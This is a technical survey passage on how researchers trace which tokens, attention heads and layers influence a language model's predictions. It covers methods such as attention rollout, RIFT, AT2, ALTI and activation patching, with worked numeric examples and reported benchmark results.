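### The argument over attention as explanation

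Researchers were arguing about attention weights before large language models became common. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied recurrent networks, which read text word by word, with a single attention layer on top. They reasoned that if attention explained a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction.

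Neither held consistently. On movie reviews, the rank correlation between attention and the effect of leaving out a word was only about 0.3 (using Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to 1). In one negative review, the network attended strongly to "waste", but other weights that emphasized "was" instead gave practically the same prediction.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected to the second test because Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text, without finding a model that would produce them, and because the existence of another explanation doesn't make the first one false. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole networks to make the same predictions with different attention, but the differences were less extreme than in Jain and Wallace's test. They then used the attention weights to guide a simpler model that saw each word in isolation.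 On movie reviews, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the alternative ones. The original weights therefore contained information about which words mattered.

Much of the disagreement was over what counts as an explanation. Someone who wants a plausible account of a prediction can accept several, but a measurement of propagation has to describe what the model actually did. The first of the two tests matters more for that purpose, and Wiegreffe and Pinter found that part of the original paper convincing.

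### Redirecting attention on purpose

If attention weights measured how much information moved, raising them should have predictable effects. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) tried raising them in four language models with at most 3.2 billion parameters. They suspected that articles, prepositions and punctuation carry context forward, so they added a fixed bonus to these tokens' attention scores before the softmax, in every layer and head.

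With the largest bonus, the average attention weight on these tokens rose by 16% in OPT-1.3B, from 0.0113 to 0.0131, and by 24% in Llama-3.2-1B, from 0.0112 to 0.0139. These percentages are relative to a small starting weight, so the bonus shifted far less than 16% to 24% of all attention. The researchers checked the increase only for tokens five positions back.

The models did not improve as the relay idea predicted:

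| Model | Effect of the extra attention |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 | No significant improvement |
| Llama-3.2-1B | No significant improvement |
| OPT-1.3B | Some improvement at 10 to 30 tokens, slight harm at 40 to 90, about zero overall |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Harm, but from only two runs |

This is weak evidence against a simple link between attention and behavior. At longer distances, the bonus may not have moved much attention. The paper reports the effects as changes in "degradation" but doesn't clearly define that score for this experiment. A bonus applied to every head at once could also help in some heads and do harm in others.

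Inserting new commas at clause boundaries seemed to help in GPT-2 and OPT-1.3B, compared with inserting random words. Dangal and Shakya suggest that a new comma gives the model another position for computation, whereas extra attention only retrieves what is already there. The comparison is imperfect because the random words also went into random places.

The paper also makes an argument that its data don't support. In a test of recalling one of four names from about 80 tokens back, OPT-1.3B ranked the right name first among the four in 84% of trials and Llama-3.2-1B in 58.5%. Attention falls more steeply with distance in the Llama model, so its lower score is what one would expect if attention mattered, but the paper presents this as the opposite of what attention would predict. A better argument against a link between attention and recall is that both models scored higher at longer distances,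 where average attention was lower. Even that is uncertain, because the spacing between the four facts also changed.

### Learning which heads to trust

Averaging attention over all heads treats a head that copies names and a head that mostly attends to a sink as equally informative. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) introduces AT2, which learns a separate coefficient for each head. AT2 scores a token or sentence by multiplying the attention it gets from the answer in each head by that head's coefficient, then summing over all heads.

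Suppose one head gives "drawer" a weight of 0.5 and the full stop 0.1, and a second head gives "drawer" 0.05 and the full stop 0.8. The average is 0.275 for "drawer" and 0.45 for the full stop, so the full stop looks more important. If AT2's learned coefficients are 1 for the first head and 0.05 for the second, "drawer" scores about 0.50 and the full stop 0.14.

AT2 learns the coefficients from deletions, as follows:

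1. Take 2,000 example prompts and the model's responses to them.
2. For each example, hide random halves of the tokens 32 times and record how probable the original response remains.
3. Adjust the coefficients until the scores of the tokens that remain visible predict these probabilities as well as possible.

This takes about 64,000 runs of the model, but only once. The language model's own weights stay fixed. Scoring a new response requires no further deletions, whereas ContextCite needs new ones for every response.

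Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared AT2 with ContextCite's approach, which used 32 to 256 deletions per example. They tested summaries and question answering by Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, and the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B. They measured how much the response's probability fell after deleting the five highest-scoring sources, and how well the scores predicted the effects of random deletions. AT2 did about as well as ContextCite's approach with many deletions, and consistently better than average attention or gradients. Its advantage over average attention was clearest for Phi-3.5-mini, where averaging worked poorly. Coefficients learned from a general set of instructions worked nearly as well as those learned from the task itself.

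AT2 is also much faster than the deletion method, which needed at least 32 runs of the model for similar quality. Scoring with AT2 took less than half as long as a single run, even when it had to recompute the attention weights from saved hidden states.

The researchers then used the scores to shorten prompts. HotpotQA is a set of questions that each require two passages, and its prompts also contain several irrelevant ones. The researchers had a model answer from the full prompt, kept only the passages with the highest AT2 scores, and had it answer again. Over 4,000 questions, the second answers were better than the first. Choosing passages by AT2 score also improved the answers more than choosing them by average attention or by the deletion method with 32 deletions. The coefficients in this test came from HotpotQA's own training questions, and the model had to answer each question twice.

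So attention weights do help identify which tokens matter, once deletions have shown which heads to rely on. But AT2 gives every token in a head the same coefficient. It can learn that a head usually copies little, but it can't detect when the head copies one token's content but not another's, which the value vectors would show. It also adds up separate scores, so it misses effects that depend on a combination of tokens. Attention also helps produce all of the likely next words, not just the one the model writes. If a model gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, it probably attends to evidence for both, and AT2 may credit the evidence for "dog" even when the model writes "cat".

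## Which tokens influenced the answer after many layers?

Information about "drawer" can reach the final position through the full stop, so tracing an answer back to the prompt requires combining the attention from every layer. Researchers use several methods to do this, and different methods can rank the same words in opposite orders.

All but the last two methods below treat the model as a network of routes. Each node is one token position after one layer, and each edge leads to the same position or a later one in the next layer. A route from an input token to the answer follows one edge per layer. These methods differ in how they measure the strength of an edge, and in whether they add up all the routes or look for the best one.

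### Attention rollout and attention flow

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, introduced two methods that need only attention weights. Both average a layer's weights over its heads, which gives a matrix A with one row per position. They then average A with the identity matrix I, to allow for the residual connection that carries each position's vector forward unchanged:

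C = 0.5A + 0.5I

Attention rollout multiplies these matrices across all L layers:

R = C_L · C_(L−1) · … · C₁

The last row of R gives each token's score for the final position. This is the same as multiplying the weights along each route and adding up the products. Attention flow instead treats the weights as pipe capacities and finds the maximum flow from a token to the final position. A route can carry only as much as its edge with the smallest capacity, and routes that share an edge share its capacity.

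Suppose a model has two layers and three tokens, with the attention rows (1), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) in both layers. Averaging them with the residual connection gives (1), (0.25, 0.75) and (0.05, 0.3, 0.65). Token 1 can reach the final position by three routes:

| Route | Rollout (product) | Flow (narrowest edge) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 → 1 → 3 | 1 × 0.05 = 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1 → 2 → 3 | 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075 | 0.25 |
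| 1 → 3 → 3 | 0.05 × 0.65 = 0.0325 | 0.05 |
| Total | 0.1575 | 0.35 |

Token 2 scores 0.42 by rollout and 0.60 by flow, and token 3 scores 0.4225 and 0.65.

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout and flow on a small six-layer model that predicted whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They blanked out one word at a time and compared the effects with each method's scores. In the last layer, the average Spearman correlation was 0.29 for raw attention, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. They also tested DistilBERT, a pretrained model, but compared the scores with gradients instead. The advantage there was much smaller, and no method exceeded 0.14.

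Both models attend to text in both directions. Abnar and Zuidema warned that both methods would be biased toward the first tokens in a decoder-only model, which masks later tokens. They recommended correcting for how many tokens each position can attend to.

### Better estimates for each layer

Rollout also relies on attention weights, which leave out the length and direction of the value vectors, and it assumes that attention and the residual connection always matter equally. In *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022) introduced ALTI (Aggregation of Layer-wise Token-to-token Interactions), which replaces the weights with estimates of what each token adds.

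ALTI splits the output yᵢ of an attention layer into a sum of vectors Tᵢ(xⱼ), one for each token j, plus a constant. Each vector includes the effects of attention, the value and output matrices, and layer normalization, which rescales the result. For j = i, it also includes the residual connection. A token's contribution depends on how close its vector is to the output:

cᵢⱼ = max(0, ‖yᵢ‖₁ − ‖yᵢ − Tᵢ(xⱼ)‖₁) / (the same quantity summed over all tokens)

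Here ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. In the earlier example with two tokens, A added (−0.08, 0) and B added (0.4, 0.2), so the output was (0.32, 0.2), which has a size of 0.52. A's vector is 0.6 away from the output, which is more than the output's size, so A's contribution is zero. B's vector is 0.08 away, so the whole contribution is assigned to B.

ALTI then multiplies the layers' contribution matrices, just as rollout multiplies attention matrices. Ferrando and colleagues tested ALTI by deleting the highest-scoring words. On movie reviews classified by BERT, these deletions lowered the probability of the predicted class by 0.308 on average, compared with 0.09 for rollout and 0.214 for the best gradient method. ALTI's scores also varied less than those of gradient methods among ten BERT models that differed only in their random starting weights.

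However, ALTI stops at the final hidden state and doesn't cover how the model turns that state into a prediction, so it can't separate evidence for one answer from evidence for another. The tests again used models that read in both directions. In a decoder-only model, even with better edge weights, we would still have to add up all the routes.

### The path of least resistance

Jin, Dong and Li (2026), in *RIFT*, score each token by its single best route. RIFT stands for Resistance-based Information Flow in Transformers. It uses the same matrices C as rollout but treats each weight c as an electrical conductance, so that an edge has a resistance of 1/c. The resistances along a route add up:

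RIFT(s) = 1 / (lowest total resistance of any route from token s to the answer position)

One weak link is enough to spoil a route, because an edge with a weight of 0.01 adds 100 to the total.

A deep model has too many routes to check one by one, so RIFT finds the route with the lowest resistance using a dynamic program that works backward from the answer, one layer at a time. Let B_ℓ(j) be the lowest resistance of any route from position j after layer ℓ to the answer position t.

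1. After the last layer, set B_L(t) to 0 and B_L to infinity for every other position.
2. Going backward through the layers, compute B_(ℓ−1)(j) = min over i ≥ j of [1/c_ℓ(i, j) + B_ℓ(i)].
3. The score of token s is 1/B₀(s).

In the example, B₁ is (20, 3.33, 1.54), the resistances of the three edges into the final position. The next step gives:

- B₀(1) = min(1 + 20, 4 + 3.33, 20 + 1.54) = 7.33
- B₀(2) = min(1.33 + 3.33, 3.33 + 1.54) = 4.67
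- B₀(3) = 1.54 + 1.54 = 3.08

The RIFT scores are therefore about 0.136, 0.214 and 0.325. Token 1's best route goes through token 2. The program scores all tokens in one pass, and the work grows with L × T² for a prompt of T tokens.

### Why sums over all routes favor early tokens

A route from token s to the answer position t has to move forward t − s places, and it can divide these moves among the L layers in any way. The number of possible routes is

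N = (t − s + L − 1)! / [(t − s)! (L − 1)!]

With two layers, there are three routes from token 1, two from token 2 and one from token 3. With 28 layers, there are 28 routes from the token just before the answer position and about 3 × 10²⁷ from a token 100 positions back.

If every edge had the same weight c, rollout would give each token a score of c^L × N, which rises steeply with distance. Flow would give c(t − s + 1), which also rises with distance. RIFT would give c/L to every token, because every route has exactly L edges.

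Real attention weights are not equal, but the bias remains. Here is the three-token example again, with the same attention rows repeated over ten layers:

| Method | Layers | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 2 | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Rollout | 10 | 0.86 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Flow | 2 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Flow | 10 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| RIFT | 2 | 0.136 | 0.214 | 0.325 |
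| RIFT | 10 | 0.065 | 0.065 | 0.065 |

The final position puts only a tenth of its attention on token 1 in each layer, but after ten layers attention rollout attributes 86% of the influence to that token. Each layer shifts some of the influence toward earlier tokens, and the causal mask prevents it from shifting back.

In a deep network, flow is limited only by the capacity of the edges into the final position. Flow from token 3 can pass through one of these edges (0.65), flow from token 2 through two (0.95), and flow from token 1 through all three (1.00). Every edge available to a later token is also available to an earlier one, so flow ranks tokens by position.

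RIFT has no such drift, but in this example it also stops distinguishing the tokens. Staying in place adds between 1 and 2 to a route's total at each layer, and over ten layers these additions outweigh the differences between the routes. This is less of a problem in a real prompt, where most attention weights are tiny. Moving along an edge with an attention weight of 0.01 adds 200, so the strength of the best link usually determines the score.

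### Testing the scores against replacements

Jin and colleagues compared the scores with token replacement on four models: two versions of Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B. Most prompts were artificial lists of records such as "river: M", mixed with filler text, and the model had to give the letter that belonged to a word. Some required two steps, from one word to another and then to a letter. Others gave two conflicting letters for the same word, and the model had to give the first. The remaining prompts were questions with one-word answers about Wikipedia paragraphs.

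In each prompt, the researchers chose 12 tokens and replaced each one twice, with a different random substitute each time. For the artificial prompts, they measured how much this changed the gap between the logit of the correct letter and the logit of a letter not used in the records. For the Wikipedia questions, they measured how much it changed the log-probability of the answer. They computed the Spearman correlation between each method's scores and the average effect of the two replacements.

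The researchers originally expected a different measure, effective resistance, to work. It treats the model as a circuit in which current spreads over all routes at once. In an exploratory phase, it did badly and RIFT did well. The researchers then finalized the code, sample sizes and success criterion before testing RIFT on 576 new prompts in nine datasets. RIFT had to beat token distance (which ranks nearer tokens higher), rollout and flow in every dataset, with the 95% confidence interval for the difference above zero each time. It passed all 27 comparisons.

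| Task | Prompts | Agreement between two replacements | RIFT | Distance | Rollout | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step lookup | 283 | 0.62 | 0.55 | −0.11 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| Two-step lookup | 34 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.50 | −0.03 | −0.50 |
| First of two values | 131 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.21 | −0.04 |
| Wikipedia questions | 128 | 0.65 | 0.68 | −0.15 | 0.32 | 0.14 |

Across datasets, RIFT's correlations ranged from 0.52 to 0.68, and its lead over the other three methods ranged from 0.23 to 0.88. Replacing the same token in two different ways gave results that correlated at only 0.59 to 0.71, so a fair comparison uses a single replacement. RIFT predicted the results of a single replacement with a correlation of 0.48 to 0.63, which is 77% to 96% of the correlation between two replacements.

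Flow ranked the tokens exactly from earliest to latest in 383 of the 384 Qwen3 prompts. In Llama it followed position less strictly, with a correlation of −0.67 to −0.55 between its scores and closeness to the answer. Rollout also mostly followed position. The true effects hardly did, because the relevant record could be anywhere in the prompt. In the exploratory phase, effective resistance followed position almost perfectly, even when the researchers replaced the attention weights on the edges with a better measure, the sensitivities of each layer.

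Much of RIFT's success on the artificial prompts comes from finding the relevant records. A score that only marked those records would have reached a correlation of 0.65 to 0.70, which is higher than RIFT's. Among the other tokens, whose effects were small and noisy, RIFT's correlation was only 0.19 to 0.33. The Wikipedia results are more impressive because RIFT ranked the answer word first among the 12 tokens in 115 of 128 prompts and outperformed a score that marked only the answer and the words shared with the question.

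The full path search may also matter less than it seems. The best route from the token containing the answer went directly to the final position in 94% to 100% of prompts. Taking the largest attention weight between those two positions in any layer gave correlations only 0.03 to 0.20 lower than RIFT's. A related score, which rates each route by its weakest edge, tied with RIFT in four of the nine datasets. Jin and colleagues suspect that content travels along a few strong routes and that the many weak ones mostly reflect position, but they have not proved this.

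Rollout does less badly in some cases than in others. Jin and colleagues cite *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) for an agreement of about 0.5 between rollout and patching, a run-time intervention. *HETA* used a version of rollout that includes value vectors and counts only routes to the predicted token. Replacing this version with plain rollout worsened results on all three of the paper's measures.

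RIFT took 0.9 to 3.4 milliseconds to score all the tokens in a prompt, while replacing every token took 4.4 seconds for Qwen3-1.7B and 11.4 seconds for Llama on the Wikipedia questions. This comparison somewhat favors RIFT because the researchers ran the replacements one at a time, and RIFT needs every layer's attention weights, which fast software doesn't store. The test covered only prompts of up to 307 tokens, models with at most 4 billion parameters and single-token answers. Jin and colleagues didn't test rollout and flow with the correction for position that Abnar and Zuidema had recommended.

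### Following a chain of reasoning

A model that writes out its reasoning produces hundreds of tokens between the question and the answer. *How Does Reasoning Flow?* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces FlowTracer, a tool for finding which of these tokens influenced the answer. It averages attention over layers and heads into one network of tokens, in which Wᵢₖ is the average attention from a later token k to an earlier token i.

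Much of this attention leads to text that has no bearing on the answer. FlowTracer therefore works backward from the answer and computes how much of each token's influence reaches it:

h(i) = Σₖ Wᵢₖ h(k), with h = 1 at the answer

It then changes each weight to W′ᵢₖ = Wᵢₖ h(k) / h(i). The new weights leaving a token sum to one, so no flow is lost. Finally, it sends one unit of flow from the question and records how much passes through each token.

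Suppose two reasoning tokens, P and Q, give the question attention of 0.5 and 0.4. The answer gives 0.6 to P, 0.1 to Q and 0.2 directly to the question, and Q gives 0.1 to P. Then h is 0.61 for P, 0.1 for Q and 0.545 for the question. About 56% of the flow passes through P and only 8% through Q, although both tokens give the question similar attention.

Dong and colleagues tested this on grade-school math problems with Qwen3-4B-Base. They blocked attention to 20% of the tokens and had the model regenerate its solution. The final answer changed in 45.9% of cases when they blocked the tokens with the highest flow, 29.5% when they blocked random tokens, and 14.9% when they blocked those with the lowest flow.

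The tokens with high flow were typically punctuation, line breaks, variable names and mathematical operators. This fits the idea that such tokens collect information and pass it on, but many of them receive a lot of attention anyway. The blocking test had no comparison group chosen by raw attention, so it can't show how much the flow calculation adds. A later experiment suggests it adds a little. Dong and colleagues used the flow scores to decide which tokens to emphasize in further training of the same model. The model averaged 39.4% on five math benchmarks with FlowTracer, 38.6% with a simpler attention score and 37.1% with standard training.

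### Rollout can be right on average

Early tokens can have more influence on average, even if position does little to predict which word matters in a particular prompt. In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) calculated how sensitive the predicted token's probability was to each input position and averaged the results over 1,000 texts of 256 tokens. The profiles were often U-shaped, with more influence at the beginning and end than in the middle.

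Standard rollout got these profiles badly wrong, because it put nearly all the influence at the start. The main error was the fixed 50% weight for attention. Herasimchyk and colleagues replaced it with a weight λ that they measured in each layer, using the lengths of the residual stream before and after attention and the length of the attention update:

λ = (length after + length of update − length before) / (2 × length after)

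If attention adds an update of length 2 to a stream of length 10, in the same direction, λ is (12 + 2 − 10) / 24, or about 0.17. The weight given to attention greatly affects the rollout scores in a deep model. In the three-token example with ten layers, lowering it from 0.5 to 0.1 changes the scores from (0.86, 0.13, 0.01) to (0.17, 0.34, 0.48).

Across 30 combinations of models and text collections, the average distance between predicted and measured profiles fell from 0.60 to 0.09. A distance of 0.60 means that the predicted influence is misplaced by an average of 60% of the text's length. For models with ALiBi, a built-in preference for nearby tokens, Herasimchyk and colleagues removed all information about content from the attention scores, and the predictions still matched well. These average profiles therefore mostly reflect the architecture rather than the words.

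Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, found the same U shape in models with random weights. An untrained model spreads its attention evenly over all earlier tokens. Without residual connections, the influence of a token at relative position x after H layers is then

ρ(x) = [ln(1/x)]^(H−1) / (H − 1)!

One layer gives every position the same influence. With two layers, a token 1% of the way through the text has an influence density of 4.6, compared with 0.69 for one in the middle. Residual connections add a spike at the last token, which keeps a share of (1 − α)^H if attention has weight α in each of H layers. With 24 layers, that share is about 29% for α = 0.05 but almost zero for α = 0.5. This is another reason rollout with a fixed weight of one half misses the influence of recent tokens.

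### Marginal attention

Another way to get a stable result is to average over the outputs within one text. Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026), in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, measured how much attention each token gets from all later positions and from itself. For head h and token s in a text of n tokens, marginal attention is

mₛ⁽ʰ⁾ = (1/n) Σₜ αₜₛ⁽ʰ⁾ ‖vₛ⁽ʰ⁾‖

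Each token's score in a head is its average attention weight multiplied by the length of its value vector. Summing the scores over heads and scaling the totals to sum to one gives a profile of the text.

The researchers compared these profiles across 67 models and 850 documents. They first removed the effect of position by dividing each document into 50 stretches and subtracting each stretch's average from its ranks. On average, a model's profile then had a correlation of 0.87 with the other models' consensus on the same document and 0.02 with their consensus on a different document.

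They also compared the profile with the input-output Jacobian, which measures how a small change in each input embedding affects the logits at every later position. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the correlation over 85 documents was 0.635 after removing the effect of position. It fell to 0.534 without the lengths of the value vectors.

The connection between marginal attention and the Jacobian is easiest to see in a single attention layer with fixed attention weights. A head's output at position t is the sum of αₜₛvₛ over all tokens s, where vₛ = Wxₛ and W combines the value and output matrices. Its derivative with respect to xₛ is αₜₛW. Applying that derivative to xₛ gives a vector of length αₜₛ‖vₛ‖, which is the term that marginal attention adds up. Marginal attention adds the lengths for each head separately, while the Jacobian combines the heads first, so the two could differ if heads canceled each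 other out. There was little cancellation in four trained models, where the combined effect was at most 17% smaller than it would be for heads writing in unrelated directions.

In a model with several layers, the Jacobian also includes routes that pass through other tokens:

J = I + (direct routes) + (routes with two or more moves)

Marginal attention covers only the direct routes. Maiorca and colleagues argue that longer routes would change little if attention along them were spread evenly. The spread can't be exactly even under a causal mask, but they expect the deviations to depend mainly on position. They present this argument as a plausible explanation rather than a proof.

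The shared profile doesn't depend on attention. Mamba models have no attention, but their Jacobian profiles correlated with the attention consensus at 0.42 to 0.47, close to the 0.50 for a transformer in the same test. Apparently, models that predict text well become sensitive to many of the same words.

### Why both results can hold

Attention tracks influence closely in one study but only weakly in the other, partly because the studies treat position differently. Suppose one measure gives four tokens, in order, the scores 10, 8, 4 and 2, and another gives them 3, 1, 9 and 7. The Spearman correlation is −0.6, because one measure favors early tokens and the other favors late ones. But both measures agree on which of the first two tokens ranks higher, and on which of the last two does. Subtracting each pair's average rank from the ranks of its tokens raises the correlation to 1.

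Jin and colleagues didn't remove the effect of position from their scores, so the huge number of routes from early tokens could hide any useful information about content. Maiorca and colleagues removed that effect, but their measure also doesn't multiply attention through the layers. Their result therefore doesn't show that standard rollout works, though other ways of adding up attention could still work despite Jin and colleagues' result.

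The studies also measured effects on different outputs. Jin and colleagues looked for the tokens that affected one answer, which depend heavily on the question. Maiorca and colleagues averaged over the predictions at all later positions, which mostly hides what mattered to any single prediction. If a long document mentions a drawer once, the word may hardly affect most later predictions but still determine the answer to a question about the key. Marginal attention would rank the word low, which is correct for the document as a whole but misleading for that answer.

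Even within the RIFT study, the results depended on whether the standard used small changes or whole replacements. When Jin and colleagues used gradients instead of replacements as the standard on the artificial prompts, RIFT no longer led in every dataset, and rollout matched or beat it in two. Neither study tested the other's measure, so a direct comparison on the same prompts and outputs is still missing.

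### Setting a memory budget in advance

Adding up marginal attention over tokens instead of heads gives each head's share of the total. This profile of shares depends mainly on the model rather than the text. Within a model, one document's profile correlated at 0.95 with the average profile of the other documents, while profiles from models with different architectures correlated at only 0.37.

Maiorca and colleagues used this stability to shrink the key-value cache, the model's store of keys and values for earlier tokens. Deleting some entries saves memory, but some heads need many more entries than others. Their method, Head Mass, decides how many each head may keep before the model has seen the document:

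1. Have the model read 200 sample documents and repeat each one. While it repeats a document, record the largest value-weighted attention each stored entry receives.
2. Keep the highest-scoring entries across all heads and count how many belong to each head.
3. Average each head's share over the documents and store the shares as a fixed table.

If the cache can keep a fraction B of its entries overall, a head with share p among H heads keeps a fraction H × B × p of its own entries, within set limits. For example, if the cache must shrink to an eighth of its size and four heads have shares of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, they keep 25%, 15%, 5% and 5% of their entries, an average of 12.5%. Once the document arrives, a separate score determines which entries to keep.

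On RULER, a set of long-text tasks, Qwen3-8B scored 95.4 with its full cache of about 4,000 tokens. With the cache cut to an eighth of that size, it scored 91.8 using Head Mass and 92.3 using KVzip, which runs the model over each document a second time. It scored 72.8 using a method that chose entries by the same score as Head Mass but set the budgets separately for each document. Building the table took 34 minutes for Mistral-7B, and the model can then use it for any document.

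The repetition step was essential. A similar budget based on attention during ordinary reading scored only 53.0, even though head profiles from reading are also very stable across documents. Evidently, the heads that attend most while the model reads a text are not the ones that need the most memory to retrieve it later.

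## Which layers and components carried the information?

Scores such as RIFT rank the words that influenced an answer, but they don't identify the parts of the model that passed the information along. To find those parts, researchers treat each attention head and feed-forward layer as a separate step in the information's path.

### Tracing routes back from the output

Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, trace an answer backward through the vectors that were added to the residual stream:

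1. Start with the final hidden state at the answer position.
2. List the vectors that add up to it: the previous state, the feed-forward output, and whatever each head copied from each token.
3. Give each vector a share according to how close it is to the sum, using the formula from ALTI.
4. Keep the vectors with a share above a threshold, such as 0.04.
5. Go to the hidden states those vectors came from and repeat, down to the embeddings.

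Suppose that in one layer of the key example, 60% of the state at the final "the" was already present before that layer, 30% came from a head that copied from "drawer", 8% from a head that read the full stop, and 2% from a head that read "red". The algorithm drops the contribution from "red" and follows the other three. If the full stop picked up information about "drawer" in an earlier layer, the algorithm can also find that indirect route.

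The threshold applies to each step separately. A vector that supplies 5% of a state stays in the graph even if that state supplies only 5% of the next one, so the vector may account for just 0.25% of the result. The algorithm can also discard many contributions that are weak individually but important in combination.

Ferrando and Voita tested the method on GPT-2 small with prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the correct next word is "Mary". The routes ran largely through heads that earlier researchers had identified by intervening in the model. They also included general-purpose heads, such as those that read the previous token, which were just as active in similar prompts with three different names.

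### Activation patching

The earlier researchers had used activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another. To test one head in the key example:

1. Run the original prompt and save the head's output at the final "the".
2. Run a second prompt with "box" in place of "drawer". The model now prefers "box".
3. Run the second prompt again, but replace the head's output with the saved one.
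4. Record how much the probability of "drawer" rises.

If it rises from 0.03 to 0.60, the head's output contains information that distinguishes the two prompts, and the rest of the model can use that information. An information flow route can't show this, because it measures how much a vector added to a sum, not what would happen if the vector changed.

Patching is slow because each activation needs its own run. In a model with 32 layers of 32 heads, testing every head at every position of the 14-token prompt would take 14,336 runs. Ferrando and Voita report that their method took 5 seconds on 50 examples of the "Mary" task, while an automated patching algorithm took 8 minutes.

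Patching also needs a second prompt, and the result depends on which one is used. If a head produces the same output on both prompts, copying that output from one to the other changes nothing, even if the model couldn't answer without the head.

In another common test, the model must complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. The original patching study compared such prompts with ones where the first year ended in 01. Ferrando and Voita object that the model still has to compare numbers in those prompts, since "00" would be wrong. In their routes, the heads responsible for the comparison were about as important when the first year ended in 01 as in the original prompts, but less important when it ended in 00.

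The paper concludes that patching is fragile, but its evidence comes from information flow routes, not from repeating the patching with 00. Patching's dependence on the second prompt is also not always a flaw, because the two prompts together define what the experiment tests.

### Splitting a run into parts that add up exactly

An information flow route discards the weaker contributions. Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DePass*, keep all of them by repeating the model's run with every hidden state divided into parts, for instance one part per prompt token:

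1. At the start, each position's own token gets the whole embedding, and all other parts are zero.
2. In each attention layer, reuse the attention weights from the original run and move each part separately.
3. In each feed-forward layer, keep every neuron's original activation and divide its output among the parts.
4. At the end, convert each part into its share of the answer's logit.

The parts always add up to the original hidden state, but the way step 3 divides each neuron's output among them is a choice. DePass measures how strongly each part drives a neuron and converts these strengths to shares with a softmax. If the part from "drawer" drives a neuron with strength 2 and the part from "red" with strength 0, "drawer" gets 88% of the output and "red" gets 12%, though "red" did nothing to activate the neuron. A proportional split would give "drawer" all of the output, and the parts would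 still add up exactly to the hidden state.

So the method needs separate tests. Hong and colleagues masked the highest-scoring tokens in prompts for Llama-2-13B-chat, and the probability of the correct answer fell more than when they chose the tokens by attention or gradient scores. When they kept only the highest-scoring tokens, the methods did about equally well, with attention scores slightly ahead.

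Another DePass experiment added false statements to prompts, trained a probe to detect untruthful hidden states, and used DePass to find the tokens that had triggered the probe. On one set of factual questions, the false statements reduced Llama-2-7B-chat's accuracy from 57.5% to 10.2%. Masking the tokens DePass found raised accuracy to 43.1%, while masking those found by an older method, which applies the probe to each token directly, raised it to 25.7%. The older method did better for two Qwen2 models on another set of questions.

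### An exact formula for a single input

Golden (2025), in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, goes further and replaces an entire run with one matrix per input token. Multiplying each token's embedding by its matrix and adding the results gives the model's final output vector:

y = J₁x₁ + J₂x₂ + … + Jₖxₖ

The method works because each nonlinear step in many current models can be written as the input multiplied by a factor that depends on it. For example, the common activation function Swish is x × sigmoid(x). At x = 2, the sigmoid is 0.881 and the output is 1.76. If we freeze the sigmoid at 0.881, the function becomes 0.881x, which is linear and gives the same output at x = 2. Golden freezes the attention weights and normalization factors in the same way, then computes the Jacobian of the resulting linear function. An ordinary Jacobian would not reproduce the output, because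 the slope of Swish at 2 is 1.09, and multiplying that by 2 gives 2.18.

The relative error was below 10⁻¹³ for models of up to 14 billion parameters, close to the limit of the computer's numerical precision. Computing the matrices for eight tokens took about 10 seconds with Llama 3.2 3B and 20 seconds with Qwen 3 14B.

The result is exact only for that input. At x = 1, the frozen function gives 0.88 but Swish gives 0.73. At x = −2, they give −1.76 and −0.24. Golden notes that the matrices would be very different even for a nearby input, so each prompt needs new ones. The matrices for the key prompt don't show what the model will do if the key is in a box.

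Even for one input, more than one formula can be exact. Suppose a neuron multiplies 3, which came from "drawer", by 2, which came from "key". We can reproduce the output of 6 exactly by freezing the 3, which credits the whole output to "key", or by freezing the 2, which credits it all to "drawer".

Attention raises the same problem, because a head multiplies attention weights by values. DePass and Golden's method both freeze the attention weights, so they credit the token whose content a head copied but not the tokens that determined where it attended. In the earlier replacement example, the second "key" strongly affected the answer. If it did so only by directing attention to the right place, both methods would give it no credit.

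Some evidence suggests that the matrices are useful beyond the input they were computed for. Golden computed them for "The Golden Gate" at an intermediate layer and applied them to other prompts. Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of the" with "Golden Gate Bridge". This was a pilot with one example for each of three models.

Approximate formulas may cover more cases than exact ones. *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge* (2026) describes an approximate linear model with only 32 dimensions that predicts how GPT-2-large's output shifts when a researcher adds a vector at any layer. The model covers many such changes within one context.

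### How much of the model does a prediction need?

If a few routes carry most of the information, a small part of the network should be able to reproduce the model's output. Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues tested this in *Sparse or Dense?* (2026) with 13 models and 5,000 passages of about 20 words. They traced routes backward at 15 thresholds, removed all other connections, and compared the reduced network's predictions with the full model's.

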